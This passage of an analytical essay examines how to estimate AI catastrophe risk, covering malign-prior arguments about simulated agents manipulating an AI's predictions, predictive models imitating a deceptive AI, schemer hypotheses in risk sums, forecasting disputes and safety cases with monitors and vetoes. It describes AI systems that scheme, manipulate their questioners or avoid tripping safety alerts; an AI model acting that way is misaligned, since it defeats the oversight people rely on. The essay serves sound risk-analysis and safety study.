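In her review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the danger is more general and would affect any powerful AI that favours simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and can reason about possible simulators. Another reader doubted this, saying that no argument about simulators could persuade him to stab his family. He thought that humans give more weight to what is in front of them, and that designers could build an AI that refuses to act when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every small conflict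 would never act, while one that tolerated some conflict could still follow a hypothesis it considered astronomically more likely than the alternatives.

The LessWrong index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, the most recent by Wyeth. The debate has clarified what the agents would need, but its estimates of bits are still guesses.

### Attempts to build a safer prior

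The simplest proposal is a *speed prior*, which penalises programs for running a long time. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, a universe that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to produce its first useful output is penalised by 100 bits, much more than the 30 to 40 that Xu's agents save. But a speed prior also penalises accurate simulations of our own universe. And the AI researcher Evan Hubinger argues that even fast programs may be malign, because a fast program can run others that nobody has selected for speed.

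Another of Wyeth's readers preferred to consider only programs below a fixed length and running time. The total prediction error can then exceed that of the best such program by only a limited amount. This is reassuring about average accuracy but doesn't determine when the errors happen. A limit of 1,000 bits would allow 100 errors of 10 bits each, and a manipulative agent could time them for the most important decisions.

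Xu also discusses choosing the prior's programming language at random, using precise historical data that distant simulators would find hard to reproduce. The choice of language can be dangerous even without simulators. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a description-length prior. For any policy a program can carry out, some choice of language produces a prior that makes AIXI stick to it, for example by making AIXI nearly certain that any departure will end all reward. AIXI then never discovers that this belief is false. Making the agent explore more can reduce the problem.

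Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* describes an AI that works with a human operator in a sealed room and seeks reward only within each session. He offered prizes for criticism and gave the largest, $120, for the argument that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. He later changed the prior, and the version published in 2020 relies on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world need. The proof covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. Christiano also objected that the AI would learn to give answers that look good to a human but may not be good.

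To fix this, Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much depends on the decision. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but a million times as much depends on its answer if it isn't. The real case then gets about 1,000 times the weight of the simulated one, so the oracle should answer as though it were in the real world. This works well in his story, but it allows large claimed stakes to make up for small probabilities, as in Pascal's mugging. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the near future.

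### Predicting what a deceptive AI would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar danger that doesn't require other universes. Suppose we ask a predictive model for the text of a full solution to AI alignment published a year from now. The model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate whoever asked. If human researchers have a 1% chance of producing a solution by then, and a deceptive AI has a 3% chance of producing something that looks like one, the model should assign a probability of about 75% to the deceptive AI being the author. Even an imperfect prediction of what that AI would write could be dangerous.

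This concern is more practical than the one about simulators in the Game of Life, because it requires only a kind of agent already on the company's list. The company would run the same risk if it asked a model to predict the report that will one day convince the company that its coding agent is safe, because in some of the futures where that report exists, a schemer wrote it.

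## From priors to a risk estimate and a decision

To decide whether to release its agent, the company needs more than probabilities for what the agent wants. It also needs the probability of serious harm under each hypothesis. The overall risk is

P(harm) = Σ P(hypothesis) × P(harm given the hypothesis)

Suppose the company puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% if the agent has the intended goals, 2% if it is reward-seeking and 20% if it has a hidden long-term goal. With the original priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is

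0.5 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0285

or about 2.9%. A schemer has only a tenth of the probability but accounts for 70% of the risk. The counting arguments gave the company no way to choose between 3% and 30% for a schemer. If it scales the other two priors in proportion, 3% gives a total risk of 1.5% and 30% gives 6.7%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates for humanity as a whole need more steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help with them. He divides the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The table sets his figures beside those of Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave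 them in a critique, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
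| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Hypotheses about goals affect the estimate mainly through premise 3. Carlsmith thinks that strongly penalising visible power-seeking in training might remove much of it, and that only some systems would have reason to pretend to be safe. Soares thinks that making an AI keep deferring to people would require a mastery of its internal workings that nobody is close to having. Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the gap between the two totals.

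Carlsmith calls his estimate unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises give overall estimates from about 1% to 40%, and his central figure moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that starts when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Someone who now considers the first two premises practically certain, but keeps his figures for the other four, would get 9.9%. A risk estimate can therefore change a lot without any change in beliefs about what goals AI systems will have.

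### Whether long chains give low answers

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, they will give each a probability of around one half, and the product will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He suspects that Carlsmith's 5% comes largely from this habit.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is also about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version.

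Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. The difficulty is in estimating them, because one underlying fact may make several steps likely at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at handling AI. If it is, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and someone who treats them as independent gets 12.5%. The true figure is

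0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

If the first step happened, someone who updated properly would conclude that the world is probably bad at handling AI. They would then put the second step at 82% and, if that happened too, the third at 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the same 36.5%.

Premises 4 and 5 may be linked in this way. Soares thinks that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that governments would waste any warning they got, as he thinks they did after the coronavirus pandemic. In replies printed with the critique, Carlsmith says he had considered raising the probability of premise 5 to allow for the link. But he expects that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. There is a little recent evidence about how developers respond to much smaller warnings.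 After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, though this doesn't show that competing companies and governments would agree to a long pause.

Soares also points out that we could write the chain for survival instead. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when it might be better to ask how we could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

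Carlsmith answers that some claims really do require many things to be true, so it makes sense to estimate their probability in many steps. One example is the claim that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be eaten by a shark as lightning strikes. But humanity may not need all three of Soares's conditions, since we might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

Writing out both chains is still a useful check, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative 22.5% for survival leave 72.5% that neither chain covers. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to find the missing routes to catastrophe or survival before trusting either figure.

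### Averaging estimates that disagree

Suppose three advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 80%. The arithmetic mean is about 28%. Another method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean (here the cube root of the product) and converts the result back to a probability:

(0.001 × 0.0526 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0595, or 5.6%

The arithmetic mean is the probability of a catastrophe if exactly one adviser is right and each is equally likely to be the one. It is the same kind of sum as the company's total for its three hypotheses, and it is the number to use for a bet. The geometric mean of the odds is a good estimate of what the advisers would conclude if they judged their shared evidence without error, provided that each has multiplied the correct odds by a random factor and these factors tend to cancel out.

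Confusing the arithmetic mean of probabilities with the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and a person who takes many such bets will gain an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, so a person who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

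The geometric mean also depends heavily on the most extreme answers. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 5.6% to 0.6%. If the sceptic stays at 0.1% but the most worried adviser says 99.99% instead of 80%, the geometric mean rises to 45%, above the arithmetic mean of 35%. Few people can tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so a method that relies on the difference needs a limit on extreme answers.

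### Bates's simulations

An unusually low estimate from 2022 depended on the choice of average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step in a model like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates took the geometric mean of the products' odds to get the headline figure of 1.6%.

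Bates explains that a low probability at any one step makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, so we probably live in a low-risk world. But the probability that someone should bet on is the arithmetic mean, which is still 25%, the same as if both steps were known to have a probability of 50%.

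The overall risk can therefore be high even if most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe. One reader put the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulations at about 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Even that may be too low, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and picking each answer from a different person removes this correlation. Bates also acknowledged flaws in the survey, such as a question about alignment that respondents understood in different ways.

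### The humble cosmologist

Arithmetic means have their own problem, because a small weight on an alarming hypothesis can determine the result. In the draft essay *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that we live in a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to 1. The journalist takes the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

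The cosmologist objects that his median was 10⁻⁵⁰. About nine-tenths of the mean comes from the top range, between 10% and 100%, to which he assigned only a 1% probability. The essay then imagines a device that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The journalist's figure implies that the device should be used, because it would reduce the total risk by more than three-quarters, but the author would refuse to use it.

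One reader replied that the averaging is fine and the prior is wrong. The cosmologist chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as his lower limit for no particular reason. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the same method would have given 1 in 23, and with 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 2,300. The principle of indifference has the same problem. The reply seems right, but it leaves open which prior he should use. If he believes there is a 1% chance that the danger is above 10%, he can't also believe that the total risk is negligible, unless he reconsiders that 1%.

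The essay's other example is closer to AI forecasting. Harriet gives a 5% probability to a model in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to a cautious model with a 1% risk, and 25% to a sceptical model with almost no risk. Her total risk estimate is 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the first model. If she reads that laboratories have poor security, she might raise the risk in the cautious model to 2%, which would bring her total to only 6.4%. Evidence about whether to give the first model 5% or 1% matters much more, and she would miss this if she remembered only the total.

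### Why forecasters stay apart

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with good forecasting records tried to persuade one another about risks to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the participants' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

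Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the Institute found that many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI, which would explain why months of argument about AI had so little effect. Someone who expects new technology to transform the world and someone who expects institutions to adapt as they usually have bring different priors to every question about AI, and no single fact about AI is likely to make those priors converge.

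The forecasters' written reasons were also rather thin. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters didn't use quantitative models when they considered how powerful AI might turn out badly. Some speculated that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run better in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

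Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. A government that restricts what people can do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good record of judgement. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe, because no past case is similar enough, no theory is comparable to the physics we use to estimate asteroid risks, and we can't judge from anyone's record how well they predict events like this.

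Narayanan and Kapoor support the last point with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that a 95% chance of detecting this would require around a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

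These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Nobody makes that many forecasts either, so the argument works for probabilities far below 1%, but it is much weaker for the probabilities people usually dispute. Suppose a set of events each have a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 10%. After 30 events, there is about a 96% chance that the one who said 1% has the better score. We still can't run this test for an AI catastrophe, because we don't have 30 events that are similar enough to it.

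Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith has the same concern about the people he discusses these risks with. None of this shows how much to correct for selection.

Their argument from scoring rules is less convincing. They think an uncertain forecaster has reason to report the high end of a range, because one scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. But under that rule, forecasters score best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is nearer the top of the range in ratio terms only because it is the arithmetic mean.

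A government that refuses to use probabilities still acts on one implicitly. Carlsmith makes the general point that people often bet on the future through their actions, even without an explicit forecast. A government that does nothing about AI catastrophe behaves as though the risk were too low to justify the cost of acting, and it should justify that choice too. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that putting a number on a risk doesn't make the estimate authoritative. Their argument allows for policies that people with very different estimates can all accept, and they don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

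### When the range settles the decision

Some decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and would cut the loss from a catastrophe, which is 100, by a fifth. If the probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the measure saves 20*p* on average, so it pays for itself when

p > 1/20 = 5%

If reasonable estimates run from 6% to 30%, everyone should support the measure, because the exact figure doesn't change the decision. But with estimates from 0.1% to 80%, the average result ranges from a loss of 0.98 to a gain of 15, so whether to support the measure depends on which estimate is used.

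The threshold falls as the potential loss grows. If the loss were 10,000, the same measure would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.05%, so even the skilled forecasters' median of 0.38% would justify it. Governments could therefore start with cheap measures that are worth their cost even on the sceptics' figures, which would meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification. A ban on open models costs far more, so its threshold is much higher.

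For the range from 0.1% to 80%, the company needs another rule. The table shows the most the company could pay, under each of several rules, for a measure that saves 20 in a catastrophe.

| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Expected value, using the geometric mean of the three advisers' odds | 1.1 |
| Expected value, using the arithmetic mean of their probabilities | 5.7 |
| Smallest possible regret | 8.0 |
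| Worst case | 16 |

*Expected value* requires a single probability, so the answer depends on how much weight each adviser gets. If the company considers only the views at the two ends of the range, a measure that costs 1 is worth taking if the 80% view gets more than about 6% of the weight. A sceptic can still reject the measure, but has to explain why the 80% view should get less weight than that.

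The *worst-case rule* assumes the probability that makes the outlook worst, here 80%. It needs no weights, but it gives all the influence to the most pessimistic adviser. If a fourth person says 99%, the highest price rises to 19.8, even if nobody else takes that person seriously. The highest of many estimates also tends to be too high, so this rule becomes more expensive as the company consults more people. The regret rule is less extreme because it also counts the money wasted if the risk turns out to be 0.1%.

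A *precautionary rule* calls for action whenever a severe and irreversible harm is plausible, even if nobody can say how probable it is. It isn't in the table because it doesn't determine how much to spend. People who use it still have to decide that, as well as what counts as plausible. It also leads to conflicting recommendations when the precaution is dangerous too, like the cosmologist's device.

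When people can defend their weights, expected value seems the best of these rules, with a worst-case calculation alongside it to show what depends on the weights. The spread of opinion also affects whether to pay for research before deciding. Suppose the measure costs 5 and the three advisers are equally likely to be right. Buying it immediately gains 0.67 on average. If the company could first learn which adviser is right, it would buy only if the 80% estimate were right, and its average gain would rise to 3.67. The research would therefore be worth up to 3, far more than the 0.67 gained by buying immediately. This supports Bates's recommendation to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, provided that we can find out in time.

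### What safety cases assume about goals

AI developers have to make such decisions now. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a goal because AI models develop new complexity at each level of ability, which makes it harder to argue rigorously about them than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

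A safety case can rest on a prior about goals without stating it. OpenAI said in August that it was holding its largest planned run while it used smaller runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The amount of evidence needed depends on the prior. If our company wants the probability of a schemer to be 0.1% and starts at 10%, it needs evidence that is 111 times as likely from a non-schemer as from a schemer. If it starts at 1%, a ratio of about 10 is enough. Tests that a schemer would pass as easily as a non-schemer don't provide any of this evidence, and results from smaller runs may not carry over to larger ones.

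OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a reason not to start with too low a prior probability of failure. When some staff used a model that could work on its own for long periods, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. A safety case based only on the earlier tests would have missed those failures, and the next model may fail in ways that the new tests don't cover.

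Under the September proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. This is in effect a worst-case rule. If three reviewers put the risk at 1%, 3% and 6%, and a run should stop above 5%, their average would let it continue but the veto would stop it. The veto protects against one overconfident manager, but it helps less if all the reviewers have learned from the same colleagues to expect the same motives.

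The proposal would also pause a run automatically if nobody responds to a serious safety alert in time. This safeguard requires no assumptions about the model's motives, although a careful schemer would try not to set off the alert. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading another model's work. This matters for risk estimates because a model with bad motives could pass them on to other models, and their failures would then not be independent.

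Safeguards can make the prior less important. Suppose the company keeps its agent away from live systems, which cuts the chance of serious harm from a schemer from 20% to 2% and leaves its other estimates unchanged. Raising the prior for a schemer from 3% to 30% then raises the total risk from 1.0% to 1.3%, compared with 1.5% to 6.7% without the safeguard. A developer that can't settle what its agent wants may therefore get more from limiting what the agent can do than from further argument about its goals. It needs good evidence that the limits work, since its risk estimate depends on them.

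### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. **Outcome.** Find out what the probability refers to, by what date and on what conditions. Carlsmith's 5% is for a catastrophe by 2070, while Bates's 1.6% has no deadline and assumes that somebody builds AGI.
2. **Prior about goals.** Find the number that expresses a view about what AI systems will want. If there isn't one, work out what the conclusion requires it to be. Then make it three times larger and three times smaller and recalculate.
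3. **Missing hypotheses.** Check how much probability the estimate leaves for agents nobody has described, and how much harm it assumes they would do.
4. **Links between steps.** In a chain of premises, check that each probability takes the earlier steps as true. Write a second chain for the good outcome and see whether the two totals add up to roughly 100%.
5. **Averages.** If the figure combines several views, find out which average produced it and how much comes from the most extreme view.
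6. **Selection.** Ask how the forecasters, past cases and arguments came to be included, and who might have been left out.
7. **Evidence.** Ask what observation would change the estimate, and how much more likely that observation is under one hypothesis than under another.
8. **Decision.** Calculate the probability at which the decision would change. If the whole range of reasonable estimates lies on one side of it, stop refining the number.
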